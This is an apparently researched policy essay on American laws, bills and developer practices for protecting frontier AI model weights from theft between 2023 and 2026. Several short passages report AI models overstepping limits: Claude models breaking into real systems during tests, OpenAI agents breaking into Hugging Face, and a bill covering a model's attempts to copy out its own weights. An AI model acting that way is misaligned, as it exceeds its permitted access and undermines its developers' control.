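RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified to Congress at least three times in the spring of 2023. On 8 March, he warned in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) that the computing hardware used for AI could be "stolen or subverted". He proposed tracking the hardware but did not mention the theft of models.

Six weeks later, Matheny told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the thought of AI-designed cyber and biological weapons kept him awake (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He thought the models behind them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. Some researchers were then calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Matheny thought the strongest argument for one was that American labs needed to "get their cybersecurity together". FCW's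 *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) also quoted his warning that others could steal and misuse technology developed for harmless purposes.

In his written testimony for the April hearing, Matheny made two proposals that later became policy. He said that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models, and that the Pentagon should put "strong cybersecurity requirements" in its contracts with AI developers to prevent theft. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that June, Matheny (2023) extended the second proposal to all federal contracts and suggested reports on training runs above 10^26 operations.

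Four months later, Biden's executive order used the same act and the same threshold. Matheny had suggested requiring reports on any cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, but the order's threshold for clusters was equivalent to about 100,000 chips, each with a maximum of 10^15 operations a second. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. The idea of writing security into contracts did not become law until December 2025, and that law covered only the Pentagon.

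Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, four days after his company and six others made their promises to the White House. Amodei (2023) warned in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that within two or three years AI might fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Someone could get such a model by building one, adapting an open one or stealing one from a company's servers. He asked senators for considerably more than he had promised the White House, saying companies like his "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" when they stored their models.

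Amodei's estimate was reasonable, since the same concern led Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 twenty-two months later. He also made a version of Bostrom's argument about a safe lead, telling the senators that protecting chips and models would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

Other senators were more worried about models that companies gave away. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about LLaMA. At a later hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, one senator said that releasing trained weights publicly helped foreign governments as well as start-ups and researchers.

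### Frameworks that never became law

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an American AI law. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and the government would use export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Export controls restrict what companies can sell, so the framework would have done less to prevent theft, though the licensing body could have made security a condition of a licence.

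In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework limited to extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It would have required developers of the largest models to meet cybersecurity standards to prevent models from being stolen or leaked before release. This was close to what Amodei had requested. The senators turned the framework into a bill that December, but it expired when the congressional term ended a few weeks later.

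### California's two attempts, and New York's law

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a stronger duty on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have had to put in place reasonable protections against unauthorised access, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is an attacker, usually backed by a state, that can stay hidden in a network for a long time. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours.

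The word "reasonable" would have been hard to interpret. RAND had concluded three months earlier that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, so a court might have had to decide how hard a company must try to stop an attacker it probably couldn't stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for other reasons. He objected mainly that it covered only large, expensive models, whatever people used them for, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. This is a fair criticism of a general safety law but a weak objection to the security duty, because the most expensive models are generally the ones a rival would most want to steal.

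Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year later. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Under SB 1047, the state would have judged whether a company's protections were good enough for the danger. Under SB 53, the company sets its own standard and the state can punish it for falling short. A company that promises ambitious defences therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises modest ones, so companies may promise less. Still, SB 53 gives legal force to the kind of policy that companies used to be free to ignore. It also requires a developer to publish and justify any important change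 to its framework within 30 days, which would make it harder to quietly narrow a security standard just before a release.

SB 53 is weakest on reporting. A developer has to tell the state about unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised removal of them, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If Chinese intelligence secretly copied a frontier model and kept it for research, the law would probably not require the developer to report it.

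New York's RAISE Act was stricter in this respect when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It required a company's safety plan to cover security against "sophisticated actors". A company would also have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring much of it into line with SB 53. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

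### The guide that Congress asked the NSA to write

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in April 2025 that staff at the Chinese company DeepSeek had infiltrated American models and broken companies' terms of service. China's embassy called the claims "groundless". The Washington Times (2025) reported that the House Judiciary Committee was also studying ways to stop the theft of AI data, including model weights.

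In June 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) with one other member from each party. The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar called AI "a strategic asset".

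The bill was unusually well informed. It covered algorithmic secrets as well as weights, and its definition of theft included the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover some distillation. The NSA would have had to identify any levels of security that companies couldn't reach without substantial government involvement, and describe what a highly secure government project to build AI might look like. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states. RAND runs several such centres and had published such a study, though the bill didn't name RAND. The sponsors added that the part about government involvement didn't authorise any regulation.

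Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly sponsored a Senate version. Young said foreign adversaries were racing to steal advanced AI, according to MeriTalk. In the bill, the senators asked for measures to protect weights and counter insider threats, FedScoop reported. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), collected in February 2026, still listed it as not enacted.

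By then, Congress had put a much shorter version into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the yearly law on defence policy, which took effect on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the provision. It differs from the House bill as follows:

| | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, as enacted |
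| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced groups | States |
| What to prevent | Theft, with weights and algorithms named | Theft and sabotage, with no mention of weights |
| Work with developers | Required | Optional |
| Role of government | The NSA must say where companies would need its help | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | Progress report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
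| Readers | The public gets a version | The NSA decides who gets it and may classify it |

If Congress had kept the House bill's deadlines, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026. As of early December, the NSA doesn't appear to have published any such guidance. It may have given a classified version to some companies, which the law allows. Some secrecy is sensible, but the House bill already allowed for that with a classified annex.

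The NSA has published guidance on related subjects. In September 2026, it warned, with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists the recommended defences, such as looking for unusual accounts and slightly altering answers to suspected distillers. These don't protect weights from someone inside the network. In October, NSA (2026) published ten practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions their users didn't intend. Those actions can include moving sensitive data out of a system, but the guidance covers a company's own AI, not foreign spies.

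The NSA centre responsible for the guidance is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Trump ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The NSA includes protecting models from theft in its definition of the centre's work on its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page.

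### Rules for the Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 of the same defence act is the closest thing to a binding federal duty. It requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and to make the Pentagon's contractors follow it. The framework would cover algorithmic secrets as well as weights, source code and training data. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

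The provision requires security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. Neither the White House commitments nor SB 53 comes close to that standard. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, called the provision "an important first".

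The law has some large gaps. Companies that don't work for the Pentagon can ignore it. It sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update to Congress, which was due in mid-June 2026. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI, and an official who thinks speed matters most could use that clause to keep the requirements light.

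The rules might still protect models that ordinary customers use. If a company sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, securing only the military copy would do little good, because a spy could steal the weights from the machines that serve other customers. But the law also requires the secretary to tailor the requirements narrowly, and a company could argue that they apply only to the systems it runs for the military.

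Existing guidance could also become binding through contracts. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on a series of publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. In 2026, NIST released a draft in that series on AI data centres. The draft is voluntary for companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST documents have become requirements in government contracts.

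The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied for the provision, citing model theft, according to its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Lawfare described AI security as one of the safety-related subjects on which Congress and the Pentagon seemed to agree. The provision also fits how governments usually buy things, since a customer can set conditions without claiming a power to regulate the whole industry.

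### Hearings and letters in 2026

Congress often discussed AI theft in 2026. On 16 April, the House China committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. Ro Khanna, by then its senior Democrat, asked witnesses about distillation (House Select Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, 2026). Six days later, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Stealth Stealing", whose witnesses included Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University.

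Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley then wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They asked how the companies detected Chinese spies and managed insider threats, whether they could stop Chinese thieves from taking their models, and whether they had a policy of telling the government about security threats (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). The senators could not require answers, though the Commerce Department had required them for some of the same questions under Biden's order.

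A hearing on 25 June dealt with economic espionage more broadly. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House China committee that China combined hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and investments to acquire Western technology. John Yang, who leads an Asian American civil rights group, wanted "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reported that other speakers also warned against treating everyone of Chinese descent as a suspect.

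In another 2026 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta, members of Congress discussed reports that unauthorised users had accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside supplier. They correctly noted that this was "not model-weight theft", a distinction many politicians don't make.

Khanna's letters of 30 September were the most specific about weights. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and details of their defences. He combined the argument about misuse with the argument about the race, writing that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out America's lead with a click. The companies didn't immediately comment, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan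 demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, and none appears to have published a reply since.

On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee released their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap", by which they meant distillation. The published findings, set out by the Homeland Security Committee, also cover dependence on Chinese technology, but none is about stolen weights.

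### The bills on the table

Only some of the current bills mention theft. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the most detailed. Its list of "covered incidents" starts with the theft of weights and includes attempted thefts, serious weaknesses that could allow a theft, and a model's attempts to copy its own weights out. Unlike in California, an incident would count even if nobody was hurt. But the bill concerns AI for the Defense Department, so its reach is as limited as that of section 1513. The House Armed Services Committee's draft text of next year's defence act also includes an incident reporting programme for the Pentagon's AI.

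The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, deals with distillation and would again rely on voluntary standards. One of its sponsors, Democrat George Whitesides, said every month without theft "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Three larger proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They mainly address what models can do and how they behave, and whether they covered weight security would probably depend on what the regulator decided to examine. The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators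 inside the companies, where they would be well placed to notice poorly protected weights even if that wasn't their job.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports proposed fines of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An order to the company would not stop a stolen copy from running, so this power works only if nobody has stolen the weights.

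### Why agreement produced so little law

Hardly anyone in Congress wants China to have America's best models, but members disagree about whether to force companies to prevent it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill on the NSA's playbook, called this a central disagreement in AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November 2026 he introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA before release. Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing under its own testing framework. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI.

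Both sides of this dispute can draw arguments from the rivalry with China. Lawmakers have a reason to require better security if they fear that China will steal American models, and a reason not to burden American companies if they fear that China will overtake them. Many lawmakers fear both, and Section 1513 reflects both concerns. It requires strict protection but also directs the secretary to take into account the harm from delay.

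The defence act is also one of the few large policy laws that Congress passes every year, and the committees that write it oversee the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They can tell the NSA to write a guide or the Pentagon to change its contracts with little opposition. A duty on all AI companies would involve other committees, whose leaders protect their jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI for this reason.

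A general law would also have to settle whether it overrides state laws. A Senate draft from September would have given AI companies a duty of care but overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That duty could arguably have included protecting their weights. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which could have stopped California from fixing the gap in SB 53. Trahan has since proposed keeping stronger state laws, which may lose the bill some Republican votes.

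Lawmakers have also felt less pressure to act on weight theft because nobody has shown them a stolen frontier model. By contrast, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and companies have shown lawmakers evidence of distillation. Under current law, a company that discovered the theft of a frontier model might not have to tell the federal government.

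Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. If the China committee continues, its Democrats could use subpoenas to get the answers Khanna asked for in September. Passing a law will be harder. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts some bipartisan openings but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump if every member voted.

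## What developers asked for and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Congress left most AI companies free to set their own security, but some of them asked for rules. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights*, its 2023 response to the British government, describes the company as "a consistent advocate" of stronger cybersecurity at frontier developers. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened their defences considerably, but both reportedly remained vulnerable to foreign spies, a threat they had warned about.

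### Anthropic's two-person rule

Anthropic made its first detailed proposals in *Frontier Model Security*, a blog post dated 25 July 2023, the day Amodei asked senators for stringent security standards. Its main recommendation was two-party control, which Anthropic compared to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. With this control, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system that companies use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.

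Nevo's made-up example of 50 employees gives a rough idea of the benefit of requiring two people. If each employee has a 2% chance of being willing to leak the weights, and any of them could do it alone, the chance of a leak is about 64%. If a leak takes two willing people, the chance falls to about 26%, even assuming that any two would find each other. The benefit shrinks if honest colleagues approve requests without reading them.

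Anthropic also wanted AI companies to follow two existing standards, Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. Together they create a chain of custody for tracing a model in use back to the company that developed it. This does more to reveal tampering than to prevent copying, though an attacker who slips malicious code into a company's software could also use that code to steal weights.

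In the post, Anthropic suggested that governments enforce these practices by making them a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, software makers had invested heavily to keep their federal contracts. Many frontier developers rent computers from American cloud companies, so Anthropic expected such conditions to work much like regulation of the whole market and to take effect sooner. Congress adopted part of this approach in December 2025, but only for the Pentagon's suppliers.

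### OpenAI's six measures

OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) on 3 May 2024, four weeks before RAND's final report. It started from a practical problem. Someone with a fortune in cryptocurrency can keep the keys on a device that never touches the internet. A company can't do that with model weights, because customers reach the model online and researchers need the weights to train new versions. OpenAI proposed six measures for protecting weights that have to stay in use:

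1. Encrypt the weights so that only approved AI chips can decrypt them.
2. Let the most sensitive systems work offline, and separate the customers of a shared cloud so thoroughly that an intruder in one customer's area can't reach another's. The cloud company's own engineers shouldn't be able to reach the weights either.
3. Fortify data centres, ban people from carrying storage devices in or out, and explore remote "kill switches" that could cut off a site or wipe its data.
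4. Audit the infrastructure against security standards specific to AI.
5. Use AI to search security records that are too large for human analysts.
6. Build overlapping defences, and keep looking for ways to break them.

The first proposal, from OpenAI, is the most ambitious. Encryption normally protects a file on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the computer can copy them then. Under the proposal, each chip has its own cryptographic identity and can prove that it is genuine and unaltered. The company encrypts the weights for a particular chip or group of chips, and they stay encrypted until they reach it. A thief who copied the disk or took over the server around the chip would get only encrypted data.

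OpenAI admitted that the technology was immature, that similar protection for ordinary processors had suffered from security flaws, and that success on AI chips was "far from given". It asked researchers, industry and governments to work on all six measures but, unlike Anthropic, didn't propose making any of them compulsory.

OpenAI's own controls in 2024 were more conventional. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, more than one person had to approve access to unreleased weights. The company also restricted outgoing traffic and used undisclosed detection measures.

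### From advice to a demand for binding standards

In March 2025, both companies advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked for channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, faster security clearances for companies' staff, and new security standards for AI computing clusters. OpenAI focused on other subjects, including export controls, copyright and relief from state AI laws.

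Amodei spoke about espionage the same month at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought that companies like his were almost certainly targets of Chinese industrial espionage, and that some secrets worth $100 million were just a few lines of code. He suspected that some thieves might be succeeding, and he wanted the government's help in dealing with the problem.

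In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had thought it too early for most binding rules, because lawmakers might write useless requirements and miss the real dangers, so it had supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. He argued that the risks were now clear and that AI should be regulated like aircraft. Developers of advanced models would have to meet strong standards for protecting their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers. On weight security, he was returning to the position he had given senators in 2023.

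The proposal would also let the government block a model, but only over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that accelerates the other three. A regulator apparently couldn't block a model just because its developer guarded the weights badly. The accompanying legislative framework from Anthropic (2026) has stronger reporting rules than existing law. It counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. That would fix the gap in California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

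### Tents and fingerprint scanners

In July 2025, people inside OpenAI described its internal security to the Financial Times. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian account of the newspaper's report, describes a policy called "information tenting", which OpenAI introduced in its San Francisco offices from the summer of 2024. The policy sharply reduced the number of people who could learn about new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office.

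OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers isolated from the internet and other networks, and it required a fingerprint scan to enter some rooms. To protect model weights, it blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved. Paul Nakasone, who had warned companies about theft in 2023 as head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. That October, the company hired Palantir's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as its own.

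These are substantial changes, and some resemble what Aschenbrenner had called for shortly before. Commercial competition also seems to have played a part, since OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 but sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. The tents mostly protect algorithmic secrets, and OpenAI added separate defences against distillation.

OpenAI's public accounts are less specific. *Security on the path to AGI* mentions access controls, monitoring, cryptographic protection and supplier security, but gives few details that an outsider could check.

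By spring 2025, Anthropic had also built an in-house security team and said it would sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. But contractors remained a weak point. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few workers at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could have used Mythos Preview, a model too dangerous for general release, without the filters that block biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and that nobody took any weights.

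### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had put off pretraining its next frontier model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the main security measures:

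- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.
- It had built highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
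- It was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude was helping to write.

The number of fixes is hard to interpret because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Amodei also thought the number was typical of what AI was finding across the industry. Replacing outside software removes a route like the one the SolarWinds attackers used, but the new code will have flaws too, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them. The restricted clusters are probably the most important change because they limit where a thief can find the weights.

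Anthropic wanted the delay not only because of the risk of theft but also to improve the model's alignment, for example with better training data and tasks. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several incidents that summer in which Claude models got into real computer systems, or took other unauthorised actions online, during tests. In those cases the danger came from the models' own actions rather than from theft.

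Anthropic's six-week delay to improve weight security came at the start of training, before there were any weights to steal. This is the right time, because a company that waits until the model is finished has already exposed the weights. Some coverage confused this delay with Anthropic's pause in the general release of some new models, which was to improve the software that detects misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model.

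Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports. A six-week delay would give up nearly half of a three-month lead. American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, by his estimate, so the same delay would give up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. OpenAI had also accepted delays in August 2026, when it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, SecurityWeek reported, but it was mainly trying to contain its own models after they broke into Hugging Face.

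Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's announcement because no outsider saw the original training schedule and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to start. The delay was also not entirely news, since Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", apparently the same one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that, in the prospectus, Anthropic attributed the delay to protecting against weight theft and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress.

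The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts this. Outsiders still cannot tell how much sooner Anthropic could have started, or whether it had other reasons to wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

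### At or just below level 3

Four days later, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five levels. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the report. Nobody has published the assessments, and it isn't clear who carried them out, when, or whether they accounted for Anthropic's new clusters.

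Other evidence supports the rating, though. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied both companies' security and said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, had put frontier companies at roughly the same level. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic, in its risk report that August, had also acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

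A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and most insiders. But a leading intelligence service would still have a good chance of stealing a frontier model from it through a routine operation, without making the theft one of its few highest priorities. A company just below SL3 may also have weaknesses that a skilled gang or an employee could exploit. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the report, notes that the report contained no evidence that a theft had happened.

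Neither company disputed the rating in the replies the press reported. Anthropic said stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government, and a spokesperson pointed to the training delay. According to Protothema, OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Rosen thought better security would require companies to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their work. Rosen wanted the government to give companies specialist help and classified information about threats. Anne Neuberger, who had briefed companies on security while at the White House in 2023, argued that AI companies could do far more and should "frankly be required to", Free Press Journal reported.

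The rating is awkward for Anthropic in particular, because it recommends security at roughly SL4 for the most dangerous kinds of model in its own policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic should probably be trying very hard to do at least what it wants required of everyone else.

### Four possible motives

Companies might ask for better lab security because they fear catastrophe, want to protect their trade secrets, want the government's favour, or know that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors. A company can have all of these motives at once, and its staff may disagree about which matters most.

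Fear of catastrophe explains at least part of Anthropic's behavior. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before he had Anthropic's interests to protect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with several expensive choices, including holding back Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Department of War. Amodei pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

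Developers have an obvious motive to protect trade secrets, since any company wants to keep its most valuable property. This motive fits OpenAI's changes of 2024 and 2025 particularly well. It also explains why companies have adopted most of the measures RAND recommends against criminals and ordinary insiders, but far fewer of those it recommends against states.

Talk of national security can also win a company contracts, intelligence and political support. This might be why OpenAI chose Nakasone, a former NSA chief, for its board, though he also knows a great deal about how states steal secrets. Anthropic's record is harder to explain this way, because its views on safety have often annoyed the Trump administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".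 Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but thought Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

Weight security rules would be a plausible means of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. If good security costs $100 million a year, it would take 1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $500 million. A duty to protect weights could also prevent developers from publishing them, which would hurt developers of open models and help Anthropic, whose best-known products are closed. It is unclear from Amodei's one-sentence proposal on security whether open models would be exempt, although he has said he opposes banning them.

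The details of what Anthropic supported mostly count against this motive. SB 53's security requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's testing proposal applies only to models above a computing power threshold. In 2023, Anthropic also stressed that new companies without large resources could afford two-party control. But Mowshowitz criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

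All four motives lead to much the same conduct up to about SL3, so reaching that level reveals little about a company's reasons. Other choices would reveal more. A retired model has little commercial value but may still be able to help someone make a weapon. A company that cares about the public would keep guarding it until open models were equally capable, while one that cares only about its secrets would stop sooner. A company worried mainly about its reputation would keep a theft from the public, as OpenAI did after its 2023 break-in. A company could also let independent inspectors examine its weight security and publish their verdict, even if it was embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators in, and Anthropic has been fairly open about its weaknesses, but neither has published an independent verdict on its weight security.

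Similarly, it is hard to accuse a company of trying to burden its smaller competitors if it supports a standard that it would currently fail and they wouldn't have to meet. One example would be a binding SL4 requirement that covered only the most capable models. Anthropic has recommended something close to this for the industry, but it hasn't promised to meet the standard if other companies don't.

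### Who pays for a theft

Even a company that wants to protect the public may spend too little on security. The company bears all the expense and delay of better protection, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, an effect economists call an externality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and that a security measure lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. On average, the measure saves the company $250 million a year and society as a whole $2.5 billion. If it costs $300 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses will reject it, even though its benefit to society is more than eight times its cost.

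Some of the harm would also fall on the company's competitors. If China steals a model from one American company, the others lose part of their lead over China, though they had no say in how well the first company guarded its weights. Good security is also hard to sell, because customers can compare models' prices and abilities but can't see who has access to the weights.

The same reasoning can lead a company to keep too many secrets. If a method makes training safer and also makes the company's models better, the company gains from hiding it, even when publishing it would benefit everyone. Commercial motives are therefore a poor guide to how much protection each asset needs.

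Legal liability could make companies bear more of the harm. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for damage they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with regulation. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". But liability works badly for theft, because a victim would have to show that a particular attack used a stolen model and that the company could reasonably have stopped the intelligence service that took it. In the worst cases, the damage would be more than any company could pay. A security standard applies before a theft, so it doesn't depend on finding the thief, although somebody still has to check that companies meet it.
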